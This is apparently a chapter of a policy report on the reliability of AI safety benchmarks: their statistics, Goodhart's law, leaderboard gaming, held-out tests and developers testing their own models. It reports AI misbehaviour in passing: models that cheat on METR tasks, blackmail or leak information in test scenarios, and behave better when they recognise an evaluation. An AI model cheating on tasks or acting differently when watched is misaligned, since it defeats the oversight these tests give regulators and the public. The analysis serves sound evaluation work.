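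The "around half" figure depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included GPQA because researchers use it in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, but few people would read a score on science questions as a safety result. A test whose scores correlate highly with general capability can still be useful, because a model that knows more may repeat fewer falsehoods, which is good for its users. But a regulator who rewarded the score would be rewarding companies for something they were going to do anyway.

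Some of the correlations with capability are negative. The more capable of these models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. An average of all the benchmarks in the table could therefore rise or fall with capability, depending on how it weights each benchmark.

*Safetywashing* tested models that are now old, and newer results are more mixed. Wang and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that the correlation between safety scores and capability can depend on how the same answers are scored. On R-Judge, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, but the share of harmless records that a model labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

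They also placed models in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the first 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. In an expanded group of 40, the correlation was −0.16, though the change could be due to chance. In an earlier comparison of seven models, those that did well at clearing harmless records on R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm (−0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was practically zero. A regulator shouldn't assume that a correlation from a few dozen models will hold for the next generation.

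Newer models are not reliably safer, either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases, 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were too big for sampling error to explain. A developer that updates its model therefore needs to repeat the test, even if the previous version did well.

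### The dangers that common benchmarks omit

A test can measure one property well without covering the properties that make a model dangerous. The European Union's Code of Practice lists capabilities and tendencies that developers should consider when they assess systemic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with 13 of these capabilities and nine tendencies. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, and only 31 on cyberattacks and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

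Later writers have overstated the scope of this finding. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes it as covering "the entire public benchmark corpus", but the questions came from only six benchmarks. MMLU supplied 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 30%. Prandi and colleagues took five of the six benchmarks from tests that large developers commonly report, and added a newer set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam. They left out coding and mathematics tests as less relevant. The selection also omits SecureBio, a biosecurity test that their paper lists as used by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

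Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions. Prandi and colleagues then tried three language models on the sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels best matched the experts'. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then used Gemini to label all 194,955 questions.

This check was reasonable for common categories but weak for rare ones. If one question in a thousand had been about evading oversight, the sample would probably have contained none or one, too few to show whether Gemini could recognise them. The zeros are still believable, since exam questions and common-sense puzzles seldom cover such topics. The counts for common categories are, if anything, too high. Any wrong answer to a factual question could count as a hallucination, so about three-quarters of MMLU's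 questions were counted as tests of the "tendency to hallucinate".

Prandi and colleagues show that a developer can't meet the Code's duty to evaluate systemic risks with the general benchmarks it most often advertises, however many questions those benchmarks contain. They acknowledge that companies also use specialised tests, often confidential ones run with outside evaluators, so some may still test for loss of control.

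Benchmarks designed for safety have gaps too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for known risks, mostly with fixed prompts. In 68%, the model answers only one message. Such a test can't detect a model that refuses a dangerous request at first but gives in after twenty messages. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative, but even if the counts are off by a few percentage points, most of the benchmarks would still have these limits.

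Even where a benchmark covers a danger, its score may not show how much harm to expect. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail, and only 36 distinguish degrees of harm. A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxic content. In a collection of real conversations, these subjects appeared in about 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one unsafe answer on self-harm per 100,000 queries and seven on hate, a sixfold difference compared with about twofold on the benchmark. A regulator might still put self-harm first, because a single bad answer there can lead to a death.

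### How marking changes the result

Scoring rules matter most when a model does something that the test's designers did not plan for. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

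The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, though the model's behaviour was the same in each. Treating a cheated attempt as a failure makes sense for judging whether an employer can trust the model with the work, but less sense for judging how much the model could do when it tried, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. If a legal duty applied to models with a horizon of 24 hours or more, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under one way of counting and well above it under the other two.

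Faulty tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems, and automated tests check whether a model has solved each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found faulty tests.

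METR's time horizon and the two SWE-bench tests measure capability, not safety. Their faults still matter to regulators because companies' safety frameworks often set thresholds by what a model can do. A test that rejects correct solutions understates a model's capability and could keep a dangerous model below a threshold. Safety tests also have the same parts as capability tests: tasks, a grader and rules for awkward cases.

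Doing nothing can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the test. Caban reports an examination of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's airline-booking tasks. An idle agent would score even higher on many safety tests, since it never deletes a file or leaks a password. China's safety standard includes questions that a chatbot should answer, which guards against rewarding one that simply refuses everything.

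The choice of scoring rule can change which property a test measures. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Ren and colleagues scored calibration in two standard ways. The Brier score penalises wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5% among the chat models. The other score measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%. A regulator who compared models by Brier score would mostly be rewarding accuracy.

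### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a regulator allows harmful answers to at most 2% of questions and tests each model on 1,000. A model with a true failure rate of 2.5% would give 25 harmful answers on average, but with luck it could give 20 or fewer and pass. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the count is

√(1,000 × 0.025 × 0.975) ≈ 4.9

The limit is therefore only about one standard deviation below the model's average. An exact binomial calculation gives the model about an 18% chance of passing. A model that deserves to pass can also fail by chance.

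| Number of questions | Chance that a model with a 2.5% failure rate passes | Chance that a model with a 1.5% failure rate fails |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | Less than 0.01% |

Adding questions reduces the random error, but halving it takes four times as many questions. A regulator that can't add questions can instead allow fewer failures. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 16 failures, the model with the 2.5% rate would pass only about 4% of the time. But the model with the 1.5% rate would fail about a third of the time, even though it is safer than the rule requires.

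The table's figures also depend on each question giving new information. Many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, and a model that fails one member of a family is likely to fail the others. In the extreme case, a model would respond the same way to every prompt in a family. A test of 1,000 questions made up of 200 situations with five wordings each would then be no more informative than one with 200 questions, and the model with the 2.5% rate would have a 44% chance of passing.

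Adding more questions of the same kind does not fix a benchmark that tests the wrong thing. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a benchmark score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise, and adding similar questions reduces only the noise. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of single messages but in 6% of long conversations. A benchmark of single messages would put its failure rate at about 1%, whether it had 1,000 questions or a million. The larger benchmark would have a much smaller margin of error, so its result would look more trustworthy while being just as wrong about long conversations.

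### Which uses can tolerate which errors?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a measure doesn't have to be exact to rank models sensibly or expose a gross failure. Some evidence supports them. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreak prompts. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the two tests agreed, as tests of harmful compliance should. The gaps in reward hacking on Gray Swan's tracker are also far too wide for sampling error to explain, provided the test is of reasonable size.

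A single dangerous answer can also be good evidence by itself. If a model gives a tester working instructions for a weapon, that finding is valid even if the rest of the benchmark is unrepresentative. Finding no dangerous answers is much weaker evidence of safety, because a different prompt might have produced one.

Errors do less damage when a score only decides which models get a closer examination, as with the European compute threshold. An agency can allow for noise by setting a low threshold for that examination. Gaps in coverage are more serious, because a model may never be examined closely if the test has no questions on its dangerous skill.

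Buyers comparing two products can tolerate an error that affects both equally. If an automated judge adds one percentage point to every model's failure rate, the order stays the same. But an error that favours one kind of model can mislead buyers. AgentHarm's scoring, for example, may favour agents that lack the skill to finish a harmful task. Small gaps between scores are also a problem. If two models score 2.0% and 2.5% on 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.66 points, larger than the 0.5-point difference itself.

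An official tracking one company over several years can likewise accept a steady bias, as long as the questions and the marking stay the same. If METR had changed its rule for cheating between last year and this year, the change could have looked like a leap in capability.

Limits on release require the most from a test, because the score has to be accurate in absolute terms and the regulator needs evidence connecting it to harm outside the test. Many benchmarks lack even the first steps towards such evidence. Yu and colleagues found that only 38% of benchmarks tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, external regulation or a social standard. A limit on answers that are harmful in themselves mainly needs a margin for sampling error. For rare disasters, a bad result can justify stronger safeguards or a delay, but a good one shouldn't be enough to allow release.

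## What happens to a benchmark once companies are judged by it?

A benchmark that predicts safety well can become a bad predictor once people depend on the result. When customers, investors or regulators reward a high score, companies have a reason to raise it in the easiest way they can, and some of the easy ways don't improve safety.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Economists had found steady relationships between the money supply and quantities such as interest rates, and central bankers hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such regularities can be real. They depend on the institutions in place when people collected the data,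 so a policy that changes how people behave can also end the regularity. The more familiar version of Goodhart's law is a later and stronger claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Four ways a score can separate from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

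Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. Anyone who picks the model with the top score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose models' true safety and a test's errors each vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. A model that scores 6 points above average is then expected to be only 3 points safer than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to overcome, because a statistician who knows the size of the errors can correct for them.

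The correction matters more when some errors are huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still indicates a better model, but the difference in quality is smaller than the scores suggest. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, models with huge errors take the top places, and among the top scorers a higher score can go with lower quality. A model that has memorised the test could have such an error.

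Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a score and what it is meant to measure holds over the usual range of scores but not beyond it. Among ordinary chatbots, the one that refuses more harmful requests is probably safer. But a developer that maximizes refusals may produce a chatbot that won't tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous.

In causal Goodhart, a score and a goal have risen together, but the reason they did so no longer applies when someone raises the score directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, may learn to favour length. A chatbot trained to score well with it will then give longer answers that are no more informative.

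Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. An AI developer can do something similar by training a model on a benchmark's published questions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its own models as unlikely to manipulate their scores, because they weren't capable enough, but describes manipulation by later models as entirely plausible.

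A longer test reduces random error, so it helps with the regressional form of Goodhart's law. It doesn't help when a developer has made its model refuse too often, trained it to give longer answers, or obtained the test questions.

### Why effort moves to the test

Companies can make a measure less reliable without cheating. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If workers have several tasks and their employer pays for one but can't measure another, they shift effort to the one that pays. A teacher whose salary depends on exam results will spend more time on exam technique and less on curiosity. Stronger rewards make the shift larger, so an employer who cares about both tasks may do better with a weak reward or a fixed wage.

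Suppose an AI company has ten units of effort to divide between broad safety work and test-specific work, such as training on prompts that resemble the benchmark's. Each unit of broad safety work adds 0.2 to the company's benchmark score and 0.6 to actual safety. Each unit of test-specific work adds 0.9 to the score and 0.1 to safety.

| Broad work | Test-specific work | Score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
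| 10 units | 0 units | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 units | 5 units | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 units | 10 units | 9.0 | 1.0 |

A company that wants the highest score does only test-specific work and gets a score of 9 and a safety level of 1. A company that does only broad work has a safety level of 6 but a score of 2. Customers who compare the two scores will choose the less safe company.

A pass mark can also reduce safety. If the regulator requires a score of 5.5, a company that would otherwise do only broad work has to move half its effort to the test, and its safety falls from 6 to 3.5. A pass mark of 9 reduces safety to 1.

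The example assumes that the company would have spent all ten units on safety even without the benchmark. If it would have spent only one, on broad work, its safety would have been 0.6, and even ten units of pure test preparation would make it slightly safer. A score that companies can easily raise does the most harm at companies that already take safety seriously, and may slightly improve safety at those that don't.

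### Crash tests and the passenger seat

Car safety offers a precedent in which the measured improvement was real but narrow. In its small overlap test, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American insurers, crashes cars at 40 miles per hour into a rigid barrier that catches only the driver's-side quarter of the front. The test is hard on cars because the impact bypasses most of the front structure. Automotive Fleet reported that after the test began, 13 manufacturers made structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

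In 2016 the institute ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016). Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 were acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester were marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 was poor, according to Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*. These provisional ratings used the same kinds of evidence as the driver-side test, including damage to the passenger compartment and dummy readings.

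The comparison doesn't show that the driver-side test made passengers less safe, because the institute had no earlier passenger-side results for the same models. Drivers probably got better protection. But a buyer who assumed a good rating covered both front seats would have been wrong about six of the seven cars.

The institute introduced a passenger-side test in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a new round in April 2018. The two rounds may not have included the same models, so the figures are only a rough sign of progress. Still, this pattern fits the multitask argument that companies put more effort into a second task once it begins to count.

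The precedent is encouraging for regulators who can list what they care about. That list is short for a car, which has only two front seats, but a general-purpose AI model has far more places where a company could leave protection out, and some become apparent only after people start using it.

### Publishing the best of 27 tries

AI developers have also been able to raise a score without changing how they build models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes. The records covered two million contests between pairs of models, with 243 models from 42 providers. The paper found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had 10 private versions between January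 and March. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

Choosing the highest of several scores is a form of regressional Goodhart. If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, their scores will differ only by random error. When the company publishes the highest, it publishes the score that random error raised most.

| Versions tested | Average gain from publishing only the highest score |
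|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A company that tests 27 versions and reports the best result can expect to raise its score by about two standard deviations of noise. A limit of five versions would still allow more than half of that increase, because the first few extra versions add most of it.

The same trick would work on a safety test. If 27 versions of a chatbot each give harmful answers to 2% of requests, and the developer tests each one on a fresh sample of 1,000 requests, the lowest measured rate will average about 1.2%. The developer could accurately report that figure even though the chatbot's true rate is 2%.

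To see how noisy the leaderboard was, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The operators of the leaderboard, now called Arena, objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best result. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 such copies would gain about 21 points from noise alone.

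Arena estimates a smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. More votes per version mean less noise to exploit. Arena also disputed a claimed gain of 100 points because it came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen. That objection is sound, and the paper is also inconsistent, giving the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

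The scores of real versions also differ for reasons other than luck. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. The variants scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is useful to everyone. But the best model on Arena is the one its voters like most, and a company that picks from dozens of versions can match their tastes closely. For Llama 4, Meta entered a version it had customised to win votes. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the leaderboard separately (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

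Companies could also learn voters' tastes from Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data from the site. When they experimentally raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to human votes. The experiment still clearly shows that preparation can help on one kind of test and not much elsewhere.

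Both parties have a stake in this. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on people trusting its rankings.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously before release gets only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. A company that previews a model publicly must confirm in writing that it will release the identical version, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to voters, though only 47 were officially listed as retired.

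Arena did not accept the most important recommendation, to publish every private score permanently. Companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. New votes correct for luck in a published score, but readers can't see how many versions the company tried. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first reply did not address this point. A regulator that accepts a company's best result should at least require the company to disclose how many versions it tested, so that readers can estimate how much of the score is luck.

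### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in a test without its developer intending it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, point to direct evidence that the most advanced models can recognise an evaluation and sometimes its purpose. They compare the risk with Volkswagen's software, which changed how its diesel cars ran during emissions tests, except that a model may change its behaviour without an engineer programming it to.

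Gasser and colleagues describe models as adapting while they are being evaluated. This is misleading for most models, because their parameters stay fixed during a test. A fixed model can still respond to signs that it is being tested, as it responds to anything else in a prompt, but the lasting adaptation happens when a developer trains the next version on tasks that resemble the tests.

The effect on a score can be large. Imagine a model that breaks its rules in 2% of tasks it takes to be real and 0.2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of a benchmark's tasks as tests, the benchmark will report

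0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%

In use, where the model assumes almost every task is real, its rate would be close to 2%. Adding more test tasks of the same kind wouldn't close the gap between the test result and that rate. A capability test could also understate a model's ability, if the model did worse when it recognised the test. A regulator therefore learns less from a good result when the model can recognise the test.

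### Held-out tests

The most common remedy is a held-out test, whose questions the tester keeps from the companies. It is meant to prevent contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident. Gasser and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had become mixed into the training set.

In the ten-unit example, secrecy works by making test-specific work less productive. Suppose each unit of test-specific work now adds 0.1 to the score instead of 0.9. Broad work, which adds 0.2 per unit, becomes the best way to score well. When the company switches all ten units to broad work, its score falls from 9 to 2 while its safety rises from 1 to 6. A regulator that introduces a held-out test should therefore expect scores to drop and should not treat the drop as evidence that models have become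 more dangerous.

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing the procedures for writing, checking and replacing them. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. When a tester sends questions to a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can record them. Singh and colleagues point out that companies can collect every prompt that models hosted this way receive on Arena. A secret test can lose much of its protection the first time a tester uses it on such a model, unless the tester has a secure way to run the model or the company agrees not to keep the prompts.

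A held-out test can also measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, a benchmark maker, a regulator, funders and news media. Over 40 simulated months, the companies divided their budgets between research, safety and product work, and customers chose between the companies. The study tracked the gap between each benchmark's published scores and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resembled what the benchmark tested.

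When the benchmark maker switched from public to private tests, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In these runs, language models made the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator. When simple rules made the decisions instead, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

The gap widened when private questions gave more credit to skills in which the companies were already strong. For example, a simplified clinical benchmark might give 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. A company that scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning would get 0.57 overall. If the private version weights the two skills equally, the same company gets 0.60, even though its model hasn't improved and doctors who need medical knowledge are no more satisfied with it.

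Dave and colleagues built this difference between public and private questions into the simulation. When they gave the private tests the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the rule-based runs, more than 90% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and very little from companies changing what they built. The simulated companies also had no instructions to aim at the private tests' hidden weights. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well secrecy discourages companies from preparing for a test.

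A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter, but not how often the result occurs in real markets. Dave and colleagues describe theirs as a source of hypotheses, and its results depend on their choices, including how to define satisfaction. When they counted only customers who put a high weight on safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. The hypothesis is still worth testing. Before relying on a held-out test, an agency could check whether the test's questions measure the mix of skills in the public description.

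### Rotation, several measures and expiry dates

Rotation replaces some or all of the questions between rounds, so that leaked ones soon lose their value. China's standard calls for monthly updates to question banks, which is a form of rotation. But a change in the score may then come from the new questions instead of the model. A tester can check for this by reusing some secret questions in consecutive rounds, though reused questions are also the most likely to leak.

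Replacement questions also have to get harder as models improve. In Esposito and Zhang's model of benchmark ageing, a question separates good models from better ones only if its difficulty is close to what the best models can do and companies haven't been able to prepare for it. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within eighteen months of its release. Esposito and Zhang expect suitable questions to become steadily more expensive, because fewer experts can write them. This problem applies mainly to tests of capability, since a request for help with a crime doesn't have to be difficult to show whether a chatbot will answer it.

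Judging a company by several tests can make narrow preparation less worthwhile. Suppose the company with ten units of effort faces several tests, and each needs its own test-specific work. A unit of test-specific work still adds 0.9 to one test, while a unit of broad work adds 0.2 to every test. With four tests, a unit of broad work adds 0.8 in total, so test-specific work still raises the total score more. With five, broad work adds 1.0 and becomes the better choice.

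This works only if companies can't prepare for all the tests together. A model that can recognise when it is being tested could do well on all five. Gasser and colleagues also want regulators to keep the measures separate instead of adding them into one score, so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on another. In their example of automated hiring, one measure covers accuracy, another compares selection rates between groups, and a third checks whether performance holds up with different applicants. Someone still has to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

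Gasser and colleagues also propose that every major evaluation framework expire unless a review confirms that it still measures what its designers intended. Warning signs would include a sudden increase in near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the leading models, test questions in training data, and scores that improve while results in actual use do not. The last sign is the most informative and the hardest to detect. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it.

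Even if metrics inevitably decay, crash tests suggest that the speed depends on what a company has to do to score well. A carmaker can't memorise the answers to a crash test, and a stronger frame that improves its score also protects drivers on the road. Benchmarks built from published questions, which can be memorised, should expire quickly, while tests that companies can pass only by improving safety could be used for longer.

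Regular reviews can also catch mistakes unrelated to gaming. In autumn 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded two in its scores for AI agents. One score measured whether a model fixed an error after a user corrected it, so a model that was right the first time earned no credit. Another measured how quickly a model recovered from failed commands, but left out sessions with no failed commands. Arena changed both definitions, and many models changed position on the leaderboard for recovery speed.

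A leaderboard's operators can change a benchmark overnight, but a regulator that has attached fines or release decisions to a score can't do so as easily, because a company might have planned a year's work around the old definition. If a benchmark expires before its replacement is ready, the law also has to specify whether the old limit stays in force, an official decides case by case, or companies can release models without meeting any limit.

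## What changes when the regulated company produces the measurement?

A company that tests itself makes most of the decisions that produce its score. It therefore has less need to prepare for the test or find a weakness in the rules, as it would have to do to get a better score on someone else's benchmark. The score it publishes can be misleading even if each decision was lawful and the company describes the result truthfully.

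### The choices that produce a number

A company that tests its own model chooses which tests to run, which version of the model to test, how hard to try to make it fail, how to score the answers, and what to publish and when. The table below applies the first four choices to an invented chatbot. In the first row, testers hold long conversations with the version sold to other businesses, try each harmful request ten times, and count any harmful content as a failure. Each later row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

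| Change to the test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Single messages replace long conversations | 10% |
| Testers use the company's own website, which filters answers | 4% |
| Testers try each request once | 1% |
| Only complete, usable instructions count as harmful | 0.5% |

The company can now truthfully report that its chatbot gave usable harmful instructions in 0.5% of tests, a fortieth of the original 20%. It could publish the 0.5% on launch day and the 20% months later, or never. Each change has an innocent explanation. For example, most people do use the website, and most don't ask ten times. An outsider who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the company wanted a realistic test or an easy one.

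Companies can influence a test before anyone runs it. In December 2024 OpenAI promoted its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3's release. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise, but readers of the announcement didn't know the promise existed.

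Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Each score could have been accurate even if no single model had achieved all of the scores.

The reasoning setting can affect a benchmark score as much as the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. With the same software around it, Astra scored 17.5% on its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% on its highest.

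Companies also choose which results readers see. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that Google's short report on Gemini 3 Pro described tests without giving their results, and that Anthropic's 150-page system card did the same in several places. Withholding results is sometimes justified, since detailed results on weapons could help an attacker, but readers can't tell whether a company withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

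### Why weak testing suits the company

A company wants a high score on a safety test, such as one that measures how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests. It has reason to want a low score on a test of dangerous capability, such as one that checks whether a model can break into a computer network, because a high score can trigger expensive safeguards or delay a release. Half-hearted testing can produce both results. Testers who barely try to get past a chatbot's refusals find few failures, and testers who give a model little help with hacking see few successes.

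Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a hacking test. Its testers give the model each task once, with a plain prompt, and it scores 35%. If they had trained the model not to refuse, given it standard hacking tools and let it try several approaches, it would have scored 55%. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and in this case how thoroughly the company does it determines whether the safeguards apply.

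The company can stop after the light test and truthfully report a score 15 points below its threshold. This can happen without anyone ordering a cover-up if a manager decides that two days of testing are enough, knowing that another two weeks would cost money and could only bring the model closer to the threshold.

Regulators can usually trust a bad result from a company's own test more than a good one, just as a single dangerous answer on a benchmark is stronger evidence than a single safe one.

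Dangerous skills can also attract customers, which complicates the company's incentives. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, still lists the 100% among the model's achievements. A better hacking score helps promote a model while it is below a danger threshold, but can seriously hurt the company as it gets close.

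### What banks did with their own risk models

Banks provide the best evidence on self-produced measurements, because regulators have let large banks estimate their own risks for decades and those estimates can eventually be compared with actual losses. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can survive losses. Shareholders usually want to put in less. Under the simpler version of Basel II, a set of international banking rules, a €1 million loan to a company without a credit rating required about €80,000 of capital. Under the model-based version, the bank estimated the borrower's chance of default, and a formula turned this into a capital requirement. A low enough estimate could halve the requirement to about €40,000.

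German banks moved their loans to the model-based rules one portfolio at a time, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) could compare loans whose estimated chances of default already affected capital requirements with loans still waiting to move. The banks reported lower chances of default for the first group, but those borrowers defaulted more often. The estimates for that group were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual default rates.

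Honest mistakes in forecasting the financial crisis should have affected both groups of loans. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests their lending staff recognised the risk. The banks had some influence over which portfolios moved first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But that doesn't easily explain why the interest rates and the official estimates disagreed.

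*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults. Several American banks often share one large loan, so each has to estimate the same borrower's chance of default. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. The difference could reach one percentage point across a portfolio, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as 33%.

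In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied trading rather than lending. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred. If the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it an average of 0.6 times in a quarter of about 63 trading days. After a bank's capital had fallen, its losses exceeded the reported figure more often in the following quarter. This pattern was stronger during periods of stress across the financial system, when regulators most needed accurate figures. Some banks understated their risk even though regulators count the days when losses exceed the reported figure and can require a bank to hold more capital if there are too many.

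All three studies link the bias to what the bank stood to gain, so AI regulators have reason to be most suspicious when a developer's result falls just on the side of a threshold that benefits the developer, or when a delay would be especially expensive. Bank regulators can check an optimistic estimate against thousands of actual loans within a few years. AI regulators may never have a comparable record for checking a developer's estimate that its model won't help anyone build a biological weapon, and even one case would be a disaster.

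### Nursing homes and diesel cars

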